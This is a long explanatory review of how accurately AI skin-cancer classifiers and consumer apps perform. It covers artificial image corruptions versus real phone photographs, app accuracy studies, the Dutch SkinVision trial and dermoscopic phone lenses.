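Clinic staff often take several pictures of a lesion in one visit, so Young and colleagues could also check whether the decision stayed the same across those pictures. On the remote-diagnosis set, the decision changed nearly twice as often with repeat pictures as with artificially altered copies. The intervals below come from a standard formula.

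| | Altered copies | Repeat photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Lesions tested | 101 | 79 |
| Lesions whose decision changed | 16 (15.8%) | 24 (30.4%) |
| 95% interval | 10 to 24% | 21 to 41% |
| What varied | Rotation, flip, brightness, contrast | Angle, magnification and anything else that differed between shots |

A lesion is either a melanoma or a naevus, so when two pictures of it lead to different decisions, one decision is wrong. For 24 of 79 lesions, the decision depended on which picture the doctor sent. Moleanalyzer pro classified a similar share of lesions, a third, differently in close-ups and dermoscopic images, which suggests that ordinary variation between shots may account for some of those changes. It can't explain the drop in sensitivity, because random variation would have changed the decisions about equally in both directions.

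Judging by the two rates, artificial changes seem to underestimate real variation, but the rates are not directly comparable. They cover different sets of lesions, since only 79 had repeat photographs. Staff may have taken extra pictures of lesions that were hard to photograph, which could also be hard to classify. The pictures also differ, because Young and colleagues altered only the best one or two of each lesion, while the repeats include pictures they passed over.

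Repeat pictures can also differ in magnification, and some series include one picture taken with a dermatoscope and another without. Switching between the two changes an image much more than rotating it does, so part of the 30 percent may be the loss between image types rather than the effect of an unsteady hand.

However, Young and colleagues counted a lesion as inconsistent if any of its altered copies crossed the threshold, and each lesion had many copies but probably only a few repeat photographs. If each copy had an independent 1 percent chance of changing the decision, 20 copies would change it for 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18 percent, of lesions. The study's copies were far from independent, since the same lesions often changed under several alterations. Still, a single repeat photograph was probably much more likely to change the decision than a single altered copy, by more than the ratio of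 30 to 16 implies.

A fair comparison would use the same 79 lesions for both tests, with one altered copy for each real repeat photograph. Young and colleagues would also have to measure how much the repeats differ in brightness and angle, and alter the copies by the same amounts.

### The dermoscopy-only model on ordinary photographs

Model B, trained only on dermoscopic images, did about as well as dermatologists on ordinary photographs. Young and colleagues note that this agrees with Brinker and colleagues' earlier finding. The two findings are not fully independent, because one of the photograph sets with dermatologists' answers is the same 100 close-ups that Brinker and colleagues used.

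Like that finding, Model B's result doesn't measure how much accuracy the model lost between the two kinds of image. It does show that a model can match dermatologists on photographs and still belong to a group of models that change their answers when someone rotates the picture. Young and colleagues argue that developers should report both how a model compares with dermatologists and how stable its answers are.

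### Equally accurate networks that behave differently

Two networks can score the same on ordinary test images but react differently to unfamiliar ones. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls this underspecification. Training starts from partly random weights, and many settings of the weights fit the training images equally well. The usual test, on more images from the same source, does not reveal how the resulting networks differ.

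Which classifier looks more robust can depend on which corruption the tester chooses. Suppose that one classifier recognises melanoma mainly by an irregular pigment network, and another by how dark the spot is compared with the skin around it. Both are right 90 percent of the time on dermoscopic images, where the two signs usually occur together. Blur erases the fine mesh of the pigment network and damages only the first classifier's performance, while repainting the surrounding skin, as in *CAMEO*, damages only the second's. The blur test would therefore correctly predict which classifier does worse on a phone photograph that hides the pigment network, but it would give the wrong ranking for a patient with much darker skin than the training patients.

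The skin example in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* uses photographs of skin conditions without artificial changes. Several models had similar overall accuracy, but their accuracy within a single skin type varied more from model to model, most clearly for type II (437 test images) and type IV (798). Accuracy varies more in small groups because one changed answer among 437 images moves it about nine times as far as one among the full set of roughly 4,080. To check for this effect, the researchers shuffled the skin type labels among the images and measured how much accuracy varied across the resulting random groups. They describe the results as exploratory.

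A developer who trains ten networks and releases the one with the best ordinary test score may be choosing almost at random with respect to accuracy across skin types or on phone photographs. A stress test could improve that choice if the networks that do better on it also do better in real use.

### Three tests of whether corruption scores predict real failures

A corruption test is useful as a forecast if its artificial changes shift errors in the same direction as real photographs do, reduce performance by about as much, and rank the classifiers in the same order. A test may meet only some of these conditions. For instance, one that ranks classifiers correctly but exaggerates every drop in performance is still good for choosing a classifier, but not for deciding whether to release it.

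Real photographs shift classifiers' scores in a fairly consistent direction. Moleanalyzer pro gave lower scores to close-ups, so it missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms, and ModelDerm did the same with the inadequate forum pictures. Artificial changes don't necessarily shift scores in one direction. Melanomas tend to be darker than naevi, so darkening an image might raise a network's melanoma scores and brightening it might lower them. Benchmarks that apply both changes and average the results could hide these opposite shifts.

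Balanced error also doesn't show whether a classifier is missing more cancers or raising more false alarms. For Moleanalyzer pro, it rose from 21.4 percent on dermoscopic images to 30.1 percent on close-ups, where the program missed about two fifths of the cancers. An artificial change that raised sensitivity to 95 percent and lowered specificity to 45 percent would give about the same balanced error, but the program would miss very few cancers. Young and colleagues report that their altered images caused both missed melanomas and false alarms. To test whether artificial changes cause the same kind of error as real photographs, a benchmark would have to report sensitivity and specificity separately at a fixed threshold.

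The average loss depends on how the benchmark weights its severity levels. Di Salvo and colleagues weight the five levels equally, which amounts to assuming that mild and severe faults are equally common. Suppose a classifier loses 1, 3, 6, 12 and 20 points of accuracy at the five levels, an average of 8.4. It would lose 1.9 points in a clinic where 70 percent of pictures have faults of level 1, 20 percent of level 2 and 10 percent of level 3. It would lose 11.2 points on patients' own pictures if they were spread 10, 10, 20, 30 and 30 percent over the five levels. Only a survey of real pictures can show which loss to expect.

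Faults in real photographs also occur together. In a dim room, the phone uses a longer exposure and the photograph has noise and movement blur. The phone's software then smooths away some of the noise, along with some of the skin texture. The benchmark applies one fault at a time, though Di Salvo and colleagues name combinations as a possible extension.

Agreement on ranking is the hardest to check because it takes many classifiers. With only four networks, two unrelated tests would produce the same ranking one time in 24. The networks' performance on real photographs must also differ enough to rank them reliably. Young and colleagues had nearly all the other data for such a comparison, but the AUROCs of the four San Francisco models were not statistically distinguishable, so their order is mostly noise.

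No published study appears to report both scores on artificially corrupted images and accuracy on real smartphone photographs for the same set of skin lesion classifiers. Other evidence on how classifiers rank is indirect and mixed. With everyday pictures, more accurate networks generally had lower error on corrupted versions, and *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* attributes most of that to their higher accuracy on the uncorrupted pictures. With images of bowel tissue, the more accurate of two networks was not consistently more robust to corruption. Neither study compared its ranking of networks with a ranking on real faulty images.

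The nearest thing to practical evidence comes from the DermAI phone app. *Lux DermAI Clinical Dermatology Acquisition Through Quality Driven Image Collection* (2026) reports that the app's quality check was trained on skin images with simulated blur, brightness changes and noise. Using the check to filter training photographs improved accuracy by only about two points on pictures from a new hospital. The filter may still have recognised real faults well, with other differences between the hospitals causing most of the errors, so the small gain doesn't show that simulated faults are a poor substitute for real ones.

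### Turning a dermoscopic image into a simulated photograph

Researchers can also go beyond single corruptions and try to turn a dermoscopic image into a phone photograph. The dermoscopic image in the earlier example covers 2 centimetres of skin with 4,000 pixels, or 200 pixels per millimetre. A phone held 15 centimetres away records 20 pixels per millimetre, so imitating it requires cutting the resolution tenfold.

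The first step shrinks the image to 400 pixels wide by averaging blocks of 10 by 10 pixels. This has almost no effect on a classifier that resizes every image to 299 pixels. Shrinking matters only when it imitates a photograph taken with a phone held 30 centimetres away or one that has not been cropped.

The second step is blur. A common method replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, and the weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ pixels. For a striped pattern that repeats every P pixels, the share of contrast that remains is

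exp(−2π²σ² / P²)

At 299 pixels wide, the image has about 15 pixels per millimetre. If the lines of a pigment network are 0.3 millimetres apart, they repeat every 4.5 pixels (P = 4.5). A blur with σ = 1.5, or a tenth of a millimetre on the skin, leaves 11 percent of their contrast. A border with notches every millimetre (P = 15) keeps 82 percent of its contrast, and a bluish patch 3 millimetres across, which is roughly equivalent to a pattern with P = 90, keeps more than 99 percent. Blur can therefore remove the fine mesh while leaving the broad colours from deep pigment almost unchanged.

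The third step adds a colour cast. For a reddish lamp, the program might multiply red by 1.1 and blue by 0.7. A mole with red, green and blue values of 110, 75 and 60 becomes 121, 75 and 42, and skin at 210, 165 and 140 becomes 231, 165 and 98. The mole's red value is still 52 percent of the skin's, and the green and blue ratios are also unchanged. The cast might therefore have little effect on a network that compares the mole with its surroundings. A real phone also brightens shadows and adjusts contrast in parts of the picture, which changes those ratios.

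Adding an even 4 percent of glare, as in the earlier calculation, makes the mesh fainter, but subtracting the same amount from every pixel would restore it. A program can also add uneven bright spots like those on real skin, but it would have to invent their positions, because the dermatoscope suppressed the glare that would have shown the skin's relief.

After all four steps, the result still differs from a real photograph in several ways.

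| Feature | Real phone photograph | Simulated photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Structures below the surface | Glare and the dry outer layer of skin hide most of them | Still visible, though fainter and less sharp |
| Surface texture | Shows scale, crust, fine skin lines and shiny edges | Mostly absent |
| Surroundings | May show nearby moles, hair, clothing and a room | Absent |
| Shape | A raised lesion casts a shadow | Even light, and often a lesion flattened by a glass plate |

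Cropping the real photograph tightly would remove the difference in surroundings, which *Enhancing Skin Disease Diagnosis* (2024) also describes, but not the others.

These remaining differences affect the measured loss in opposite directions. A simulated photograph keeps evidence from below the skin's surface that a real one lacks, so the classifier may do better on it than on a real one. But it also lacks the surface texture, which a classifier trained partly on photographs could use. Very strong artificial noise or blur can also look unlike anything a phone produces, and a network may fail on it for that reason alone. The loss on simulated photographs could therefore be larger or smaller than the real loss.

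Paired images offer a way to find out how good the imitation is. A team could run one classifier on the dermoscopic image of a lesion, the simulated photograph made from it, and a real photograph of the same lesion, then calculate

share of the loss reproduced = [A(dermoscopic) − A(simulated)] / [A(dermoscopic) − A(real)]

where A is the AUROC on each kind of image. Moleanalyzer pro's values were 0.866 on dermoscopic images and 0.780 on close-ups. If its AUROC on simulated photographs were 0.840, the simulation would reproduce 0.026 of a loss of 0.086, or about 30 percent.

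A share near 100 percent would not be enough, because the simulation could cause the same number of errors on different lesions. Moleanalyzer pro classified 76 lesions correctly in the dermoscopic image but wrongly in the close-up. A good simulation should make it fail on most of those 76 and few others. The 5,240 pairs in MILK10k are enough to run this check with many classifiers, which would test direction, size and ranking together. However, the close-ups in MILK10k come from clinics, not patients' phones.

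## How accurate are consumer skin-checking apps?

Researchers who test a classifier in a laboratory usually know which images it was trained on and can adjust its decision threshold. People who test a consumer app don't know its training images and can't change its threshold, so they can only upload photographs as a customer would and compare the app's answers with known diagnoses. These tests show how far customers can trust the answers, but they reveal little about why an app is wrong.

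### Ten apps and 193 biopsied lesions

On 1 December 2026, *Annals of Internal Medicine* published a study in which Elizabeth Zhang, Murad Alam and colleagues, from Northwestern University in Chicago and Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, tested ten apps. According to International Business Times Australia's *AI Skin Cancer Apps Fail Accuracy Test*, they found the apps by searching Apple's and Google's stores for terms related to skin cancer. Some apps had names like "AI dermatologist" and promised an assessment within seconds. Sixteen initially qualified, but six had disappeared by April 2026.

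Trained clinic staff took two clinical photographs from each of 193 patients, and the team gave these to each app. Each patient had one biopsied lesion. Of these lesions, 110 were benign and 83 were malignant or premalignant, including 20 melanomas. The targets were at least 90 percent sensitivity and at least 80 percent specificity. Berliner Zeitung's *App statt Arzt* points out that the researchers set these targets themselves and that no regulator requires them for approval.

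HealthDay (2026) gives the percentages in the table, and the counts in brackets follow from them.

| | Lowest result | Highest result | Apps that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant or premalignant lesions flagged, of 83 | 42.2% (35) | 96.4% (80) | 2 of 10 |
| Benign lesions cleared, of 110 | 0% (0) | 80.0% (88) | 1 of 10 |
| Melanomas flagged, of 20 | 0% (0) | 100% (20) | at least 2 of 10 |

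No app met both targets. According to International Business Times Australia, the two apps that met the sensitivity target did so only because they flagged nearly every photograph as concerning.

One app cleared none of the benign lesions, but it cannot have called every lesion suspicious, because no app flagged more than 80 of the 83 malignant or premalignant ones. It may have failed to return a usable answer for some photographs, which Zhang and colleagues could have counted as errors whatever the diagnosis.

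### What a specificity of 13.9 percent means

Two apps flagged all 20 melanomas, with specificities of 13.9 and 14.5 percent. A specificity of 13.9 percent means that an app also flags 861 of every 1,000 harmless lesions.

The true number of false alarms on benign lesions may be slightly lower. The two percentages match 24 and 25 of the study's 173 non-melanoma lesions. Of those 173, 63 were other cancers and precancers, for which a warning is useful even though this calculation counts it as a false alarm. If all 24 lesions that the first app cleared were benign, it cleared 22 percent of the 110 benign lesions and would still flag about 780 of every 1,000 benign ones.

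Finding all 20 melanomas is also weak evidence of skill. An app that flagged 86.1 percent of lesions at random would have about a 5 percent chance (0.861²⁰) of flagging all 20. With ten apps in the test, one such result would not be very surprising. These two apps may have some ability to recognise melanoma, but 20 cases are too few to show it.

The result is clearer for the app that missed all 20 melanomas. An app that could detect one melanoma in six would miss 20 in a row less than 3 percent of the time, so this app's sensitivity on similar photographs is probably below 17 percent. Alam considers this kind of error the greatest danger, because the app confidently tells a user with melanoma that everything is fine.

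The next table compares two apps with the simplest alternative, having everyone with a worrying spot see a doctor. The figures are for a hypothetical 1,000 lesions, of which 20 are melanomas and the rest are harmless.

| | Melanomas found, of 20 | Harmless lesions flagged, of 980 | Share of flagged lesions that are melanomas |
|---|---|---|---|
| App that just meets both targets | 18 | 196 | 8.4% |
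| App with 100% sensitivity and 13.9% specificity | 20 | 844 | 2.3% |
| No app, everyone sees a doctor | 20 | 980 | 2.0% |

A warning from the second app raises the estimated chance of melanoma only from 2.0 to 2.3 percent, too little to be much help in deciding what to do. The app would save 136 people a visit if it misses no melanomas.

### How hard the test was

The targets were demanding for this set of lesions, because doctors had found every benign one suspicious enough to biopsy. Moleanalyzer pro would have missed both targets on the Heidelberg lesions, even with dermoscopic images. The Stanford dermatologists in the MIDAS study, who examined their patients in person, would have met only the specificity target. But unlike app users, these dermatologists could order a biopsy whenever they were unsure.

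How badly some of the ten apps did is therefore more informative than the fact that none met both targets. An app that misses 48 of 83 cancers and precancers, or flags every benign lesion, would be a poor guide by any reasonable standard.

At home, the apps might raise fewer false alarms, because most people's moles look less suspicious than these lesions. But patients' photographs are often poorer, which lowered ModelDerm's sensitivity on the forum pictures and could lower the apps' sensitivity too. People with darker skin were under-represented among the 193 patients, so the results are least certain for them.

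The sample is too small to rank apps with similar results. The best specificity, 88 of 110, has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 72 to 86 percent, so the app that met the specificity target could easily have missed it with different patients. The highest sensitivity, 80 of 83, has an interval of about 90 to 99 percent. Sensitivity on identical photographs ranged from 42 to 96 percent, a spread much too large to be due to chance. The choice of app therefore matters, but customers have no easy way to tell a better app from a worse one.

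The published paper does not name the apps. Berliner Zeitung cites a *Washington Post* report that Piel, "Blemish Types, Skin Cancer ID" and Model Dermatol were among them, and that SkinVision, one of the best-known skin-checking apps in Europe, was not. The developers of the three apps told the *Post* that their products are not meant to diagnose skin cancer, though the name "Skin Cancer ID" could lead customers to think otherwise.

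### Earlier tests, and who took the photographs

The standard review of older apps is by Freeman and colleagues, published in *The BMJ* in 2020. They searched the medical literature up to 10 April 2019 and found nine studies of six apps, according to Fitzgerald's *AI-Based Smartphone Apps to Assess Moles Are Missing Skin Cancer Diagnoses*. Six of the studies checked the apps against biopsies or follow-up, and three compared them with experts' recommendations. Clinicians usually chose the lesions and took the photographs, so the studies provide little evidence of how well the apps work for people at home.

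Physics World's *Smartphone apps fall short on skin cancer diagnosis* reports that the review concluded the apps' performance was "poor and variable" and that they had not shown enough promise to recommend. Jonathan Deeks, a biostatistician who worked on the review, said in IEEE Spectrum's *Skin Monitoring Apps Fail to Detect Melanomas* that users are not told the apps' error rates. For example, SkinVision's fine print stated that the service was no substitute for a doctor but did not mention that it would miss about one melanoma in ten.

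Of the six apps in the review, only SkinVision was still on sale when IEEE Spectrum wrote about the review. Apps change or disappear faster than researchers can test them, and the December 2026 results are for versions from April. Customers can therefore learn more from tests about apps in general than about the app they are considering.

Two years after the review, a team from Memorial Sloan Kettering tested commercial apps again for the *British Journal of Dermatology*. The center's *A Warning Against Using Phone Apps To Detect Skin Cancer* gives their average accuracy as 59 percent. In the 2026 set, an app that called all 193 lesions benign would be right for 57 percent of them while missing every cancer. An app could therefore score 59 percent with some skill or almost none.

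Kränke and colleagues (2025) evaluated SkinScreener, an app from the Austrian company Medaia, on photographs that users had taken with their own phones, which is closer to the conditions of home use. The app sorted the lesions into three risk classes, and the researchers compared the results with the judgement of three dermatologists.

This design uses the right photographs but a weaker reference standard, the judgment of a panel of three dermatologists. The study was retrospective, so the dermatologists probably had little to go on beyond the photographs. If a panel did no better than Cochrane's estimate for doctors with ordinary photographs, it would flag 47 of 100 melanomas. An app that flagged the same 47 would appear to have a sensitivity of 100 percent but would have missed 53 melanomas. A panel of three specialists is probably better than the average doctor in Cochrane's review, but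 only biopsies or long follow-up can show by how much.

HealthExec's *Skin cancer may be diagnosable by algorithmic smartphone app* describes the most favourable result. The app, which appears to be SkinVision, was trained on 131,873 images taken by 31,449 users and rated for risk by dermatologists. It flagged 95.1 percent of 285 skin cancers and precancers with a laboratory diagnosis, including 93 percent of melanomas and 97 percent of keratinocyte cancers (basal and squamous cell carcinoma) and their precursors. The researchers, some of whom had links to the developer, took these cases from two earlier clinical studies and the app's user database.

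Using the database may have raised the measured sensitivity. A cancer enters such a database with a laboratory diagnosis only if the user sees a doctor, and users are more likely to do that if the app has warned them. Suppose that 100 users have cancer and the app flags 80 of them. If 90 percent of the flagged users have a biopsy but only 20 percent of the other 20 do, the database will contain 72 cancers that the app flagged and 4 that it missed. The app's sensitivity will appear to be 95 percent (72 of 76) when it is really 80 percent. These numbers are invented, and the cancers from the two clinical studies would reduce the effect.

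The team measured specificity on a different set of about 6,000 clinically assessed lesions. The cancers and the harmless lesions therefore came from different sources, and the harmless ones may have been much easier to classify than the biopsied lesions in the 2026 test.

| Test | Who took the photographs | What counted as the true diagnosis | Main weakness as a guide to home use |
|---|---|---|---|
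| Zhang and colleagues, ten apps | Clinic staff | Biopsy | Better photographs and harder benign lesions than at home |
| Freeman and colleagues, review of six apps | Mostly clinicians | Biopsy or follow-up in six studies, experts' advice in three | Small studies of apps that have mostly disappeared |
| Kränke and colleagues, SkinScreener | Users | Three dermatologists | Doctors can miss the same cancers as the app |
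| Developer-linked study in HealthExec | Users, and two clinical studies | Laboratory diagnosis for the cancers | Cancers that the app missed may never reach the database |

No test in the table both uses users' own photographs and checks everyone by biopsy or long follow-up, including people whose spots the app rated low risk. Such a test would be expensive because researchers would have to follow thousands of people, most with harmless spots, to find a few cancers.

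### The Dutch trial of SkinVision

Researchers can give an app to some people and see whether doctors find more cancer in them, rather than measure the app's accuracy. The first large study of this kind was observational. In 2019 a Dutch health insurer invited more than 2.2 million customers to use SkinVision for free, according to AJMC's *Digital App Successfully Detects Skin Cancers*. Smak Gregoor and colleagues then compared customers who used it with similar customers who did not.

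AJMC's *Concerns About AI-Based Dermatologic Mobile Apps* reports that users of a skin-checking app had 75 claims for biopsies or excisions per 1,000 people, compared with 34 for non-users. Their yearly dermatology costs averaged €64.97, compared with €43.09. They were also more likely to have a claim for a malignant or premalignant lesion, with an odds ratio of 1.3. If 5 percent of non-users had such a claim, that ratio would mean 6.4 percent of users did, or 14 more people per 1,000. Users would then have had about three extra biopsies or excisions for each extra person with a cancer or precancer.

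The comparison cannot show that the app caused any of this. People who accept an offer to check their skin may already have a spot that worries them, and many of them would have seen a doctor anyway. Matching the groups by characteristics in the insurer's records does not remove that difference, because the records do not show who was worried.

A randomised trial solves this problem by assigning the app at random. Marlies Wakkee of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam presented one at a European congress on skin cancer in Prague in 2026. About 19,000 members of one health insurance plan took part. In one part of the design, one group had free access to SkinVision for a year and the other did not. MDedge's *AI Skin Cancer Apps* reports that the results surprised the researchers.

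| Within one year | Access to the app | No access | Difference per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed with skin cancer | 2.66% | 2.27% | 3.9 (P = 0.10) |
| Visited a doctor for a benign lesion | 3.9% | 2.6% | 13 |

The P-value of 0.10 means that a difference in cancer diagnoses at least this large would arise by chance about one time in ten if the app had no effect. Assuming two equal groups of about 9,500 people, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 0.5 fewer to 8 more diagnoses per 1,000 people. The result is therefore compatible both with an app that has no effect and with one that leads doctors to find a third more cancers.

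The trial was too small to settle the question. Researchers would need about 25,000 people in each group, more than two and a half times as many as took part, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 3.9 per 1,000. Wakkee herself cautioned that there were too few cancers to draw firm conclusions, The Hospitalist reports.

The rise in visits for benign lesions is much better established, at about 120 extra people in a group of 9,500, or around five standard errors. If the extra cancer diagnoses are also real, about three extra people had visits for benign lesions for each extra cancer diagnosis. Someone who values early detection highly might accept that ratio, but if the extra diagnoses are due to chance, the app only led to more visits.

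Wakkee suggested that joining the trial may have prompted people without the app to have suspicious spots checked by a general practitioner. This would narrow the gap in cancer diagnoses between the two groups. It should also have narrowed the gap in visits for benign lesions, yet that gap remained large. Both results could occur if people without the app mainly had their worst-looking spots checked, while people with the app also went in for spots they would otherwise have ignored.

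The comparison also includes everyone who had access to the app, whether or not they used it. If only half of them photographed a lesion, the effect among those who did would be about twice as large for both cancers and benign lesions. The trial is therefore a good guide for an insurer considering offering the app, but it doesn't measure the app's accuracy well.

In a second phase, both groups had free access to the app for 12 months, and the researchers are following them for another 24. The longer follow-up will record more cancers, but it will no longer compare people who have the app with people who do not. It can show whether having the app a year earlier makes a difference, for instance if doctors later find fewer thick melanomas in the first group. When audience members in Prague asked whether such apps would work better if clinicians used them, Wakkee replied that clinicians would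 need more advanced technology.

### How many apps have published evidence

SkinVision is unusual in having a randomised trial. Investigators for a European review searched the Apple and Google stores across 44 countries in 2024 and found 1,746 apps related to dermatology, of which 420 met their criteria. Dermatology Times reports that 60 percent of these were for laypeople and 40 percent for clinicians. About 20 percent of the 420 had a link to research indexed in PubMed, the main database of medical papers, and the investigators counted five randomised trials.

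Many of the 420 apps do not claim to recognise cancer, so the lack of research is more serious for some than for others. An app that reminds people to apply a cream needs less testing than one that tells them a mole is harmless. A link to a published paper is also a low standard, since the paper may describe an earlier version or a study in which the app did poorly. Because AI products were multiplying, the investigators searched again in 2026 for skin cancer screening apps alone.

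A 2023 American survey of 41 dermatology apps that use AI found a similar lack of evidence. According to AJMC, none had approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States. Alam links the poor results to the lack of rules, because developers have little reason to work towards a minimum standard that nobody enforces. He and his colleagues propose that the FDA or another regulator evaluate the apps and publish the results.

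In Germany, an app counts as a medical device if its maker gives it a medical purpose, such as detecting skin cancer, according to Berliner Zeitung. A note in the app store that it is "not a medical device" does not exempt it if the advertising or instructions present it as one. Regulated products used in clinics, such as DERM, have to meet much stricter requirements than most consumer apps.

### AI tools for skin conditions in general

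Many people with a rash or a spot now turn to a general AI tool instead of a skin cancer app. A 2026 study in *JAMA Dermatology* tested how much such a tool helps. Participants were randomly assigned one of three kinds of help and tried to name the condition in photographs from remote dermatology consultations (Lutton, 2026, *An AI-powered dermatology program led to more confident, accurate diagnoses*).

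| Help | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Web search | 7.9% |
| Predictions from an AI model | 22.8% |
| Answers from a panel of dermatologists, presented through a similar interface | 36.2% |

The AI tool nearly tripled the share of correct answers, but more than three quarters were still wrong. Part of the problem is how people interpret the answers they receive. The third group received dermatologists' answers and was still wrong nearly two thirds of the time, perhaps because each answer listed several possible conditions and participants had to choose one. Accuracy tests that upload photographs and record the output, like the one by Zhang and colleagues, do not measure how people interpret that output.

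The AI tool also made people more confident without improving their understanding of what to do next. With skin cancer, seeing a doctor promptly matters more than identifying the type. Someone who mistakes a melanoma for a basal cell carcinoma but sees a doctor that week is likely to be safer than someone who correctly suspects melanoma but waits a year.

These percentages do not measure how well the tool detects cancer. The photographs showed many kinds of skin problems, and conditions such as eczema, acne and infections are much more common than cancer in remote consultations. A tool could improve greatly on those common conditions and still miss melanomas. The participants were also judging pictures of other people's skin, so they could not feel the spot or remember how long it had been there.

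### Do the apps fail because they learned from dermoscopic images?

Some apps may do badly because their developers trained them on the large public dermoscopic collections. The tests cannot show whether this is the reason, because most developers do not disclose their training images. Zhang and colleagues want developers to publish how they built their apps in a standard format, which would make it possible to check.

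Where the training images are known, they are evidence against dermoscopic training as the cause of the apps' poor accuracy. The SkinVision algorithm learned from photographs taken by its users, so it should handle phone pictures best. Model Dermatol appears to be the consumer version of ModelDerm, which Han and colleagues trained on close-up photographs. Model Dermatol was one of the ten apps in the December 2026 test, none of which met both targets. If it still uses a classifier of that kind, dermoscopic training can't explain why it fell short.

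The photographs in that test were also easier to classify than those taken in ordinary use. Clinic staff took them, probably in good light and in focus, so they resemble the close-ups in many training collections more than photographs taken at home. An app that fails on them may have too little training data, a badly chosen threshold or no real ability to recognise cancer. The mix of cases could also contribute, since an app trained on everyday spots would encounter more suspicious-looking benign lesions in this test than in its training data.

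If photographs had lowered the scores of all ten apps, as they did Moleanalyzer pro's, and the apps had similar thresholds, all ten should have had low sensitivity and high specificity. The app that missed all 20 melanomas might fit this pattern, but the apps that flagged nearly everything do not. Their developers may have set low thresholds to avoid missing cancers, in which case the apps could flag nearly everything even if photographs lowered their scores.

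Outsiders could test the explanation by uploading a dermoscopic image and a photograph of each lesion, even without knowing how the app works. An app trained mainly on photographs should be less accurate on the dermoscopic images, as ModelDerm was in MIDAS. An app that is far more accurate on the dermoscopic images was probably trained on such images, although part of its advantage would come from the extra information they contain. An app that is about equally accurate on both may have been trained on both, or it may make little use of the image.

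If staff in the December 2026 study had also taken a dermoscopic image of each of the 83 cancers and precancers, there would have been enough cases to detect a drop in sensitivity as large as Moleanalyzer pro's 28 points. The comparison would not work for any app whose quality check rejects dermoscopic images because it does not recognise them as skin.

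## Can better capture or retraining recover the lost accuracy?

A developer whose classifier does badly on phone photographs can improve the photographs or retrain the classifier. Retraining can reduce only the mismatch between training and test images, while a better photograph can also show details of the lesion that the original didn't capture.

### Adding a lens to the phone

The most direct way to improve capture is to clip a dermoscopic lens onto the phone. In *Non-melanoma skin cancer diagnosis* (2021), one system flagged 95 percent of the cancers and cleared 58 percent of the other lesions on dermoscopic images. On smartphone photographs, its sensitivity was about 20 percent lower and its overall accuracy about 13 percent lower.

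Skin Analytics, the London company behind DERM, presented a test of a phone with such a lens in March 2026. According to HealthDay (2026), its device DERM+ scored images that staff had taken with an iPhone 11 and a DL200HR lens. The study covered 1,074 lesions that doctors had selected for biopsy in 983 patients, and 992 of the lesions had an image that passed the device's quality check. DERM+ flagged 93.7 percent of the 126 melanomas, all 102 squamous cell carcinomas and 99.2 percent of the basal cell carcinomas. It cleared 24.4 percent of the 479 harmless lesions.

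These percentages mean that DERM+ missed 8 melanomas and cleared 117 harmless lesions. If doctors had followed it, they would have avoided about 15 unnecessary biopsies for every melanoma they missed. With 126 melanomas, the sensitivity could plausibly be from 88 to 97 percent. In the trial by Marsden and colleagues, an earlier version of DERM cleared 45.0 percent of the non-malignant lesions photographed with the same model of phone. The lens and the lesions were different, so the comparison does not show that DERM+ is worse. The results also don't show how much accuracy the lens recovered, which would require testing DERM+ on ordinary photographs of the same lesions.

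*Comparison of humans versus mobile phone-powered artificial intelligence* (Menzies, Sinz and colleagues, 2023) compared algorithms that read phone dermoscopy images with doctors who examined the patients in person at two referral hospitals, one in Australia and one in Austria. According to the trial's registration, ANZCTR's *The assessment of experimental artificial intelligence (AI) algorithms* (2020), researchers took the images with a phone, sent them to a cloud server and did not show the doctors the results. The trial's main sponsor was MetaOptima, the Canadian company that supplied the algorithms.

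The first part of the trial covered 172 pigmented lesions that doctors were about to remove or biopsy. For each lesion, the algorithms and the doctors chose one of seven diagnoses. *Diagnosis of suspicious pigmented lesions in specialist settings with artificial intelligence* (Matin and Dinnes, 2023) gives the counts for the newer of the two algorithms.

| Diagnosis | Lesions | Correct, specialists | Correct, algorithm |
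|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 55 | 34 | 28 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 27 | 27 | 25 |
| Naevus | 73 | 54 | 64 |
| Benign keratosis | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| All lesions, including three of other kinds | 172 | 125 | 127 |

The trial found the algorithm equivalent to the specialists because the difference in accuracy was almost certainly smaller than the 10 points allowed in the registration. Their totals were equal, but the algorithm correctly identified 10 more naevi and 6 fewer melanomas than the specialists did, although a difference of 6 in 55 could be due to chance. Matin and Dinnes point out that the trial did not examine how these errors would affect treatment. A melanoma that the algorithm calls a basal cell carcinoma still leads to a biopsy, but one that it calls a naevus may not.

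The other algorithm had won the 2018 ISIC contest and beaten experts in an online study. In the clinic it was right for 61 percent of lesions, 12 percentage points below the specialists. Menzies and colleagues conclude that results from experimental studies should be applied to clinics with caution.

In the second part, the researchers photographed 5,696 pigmented lesions on 66 high-risk patients. Only 18 were malignant. The best version of the newer algorithm made the right decision (dismiss, monitor or biopsy) 0.4 or 0.5 percentage points less often than the specialists, depending on how the researchers counted monitoring. Half a point is about 28 lesions. The measure is a poor guide to safety, because a program that dismissed every lesion would be right 99.7 percent of the time and miss all 18 cancers. Harald Kittler, one of the investigators, told Technology Networks (*AI can diagnose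 skin cancer as reliably as medical experts, study suggests*) that the AI tended to recommend removing more benign lesions than experts would.

A much cheaper lens can work, but it brings back some of the problems of photographs. In *The Role in Teledermoscopy of an Inexpensive and Easy-to-Use Smartphone Device* (2021), Veronese, Branciforti and colleagues tested the Nurugo Derma, a plastic clip that directs the phone's flash onto the skin through prisms. It has no polarising filter, so glare covered much of each picture. The researchers placed a laboratory slide with liquid underneath between the lens and the skin, which revealed the structures below the surface. Glare still left only about 3 square millimetres of usable image, so they photographed larger lesions in several pieces.

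One study trained three networks on 600 dermoscopic images from ISIC and averaged their outputs. On pictures taken with the Nurugo, a cheap lens with heavy glare, the combined network correctly identified 72.4 percent of melanomas and 97.3 percent of the other lesions. Its accuracy was 83.9 percent, while no network got above 70.4 percent on images of the same lesions from the clinic's own dermatoscope. The test included only 78 lesions, 18 of them melanomas, so chance is a likelier explanation for the difference than a real advantage of the cheap lens.

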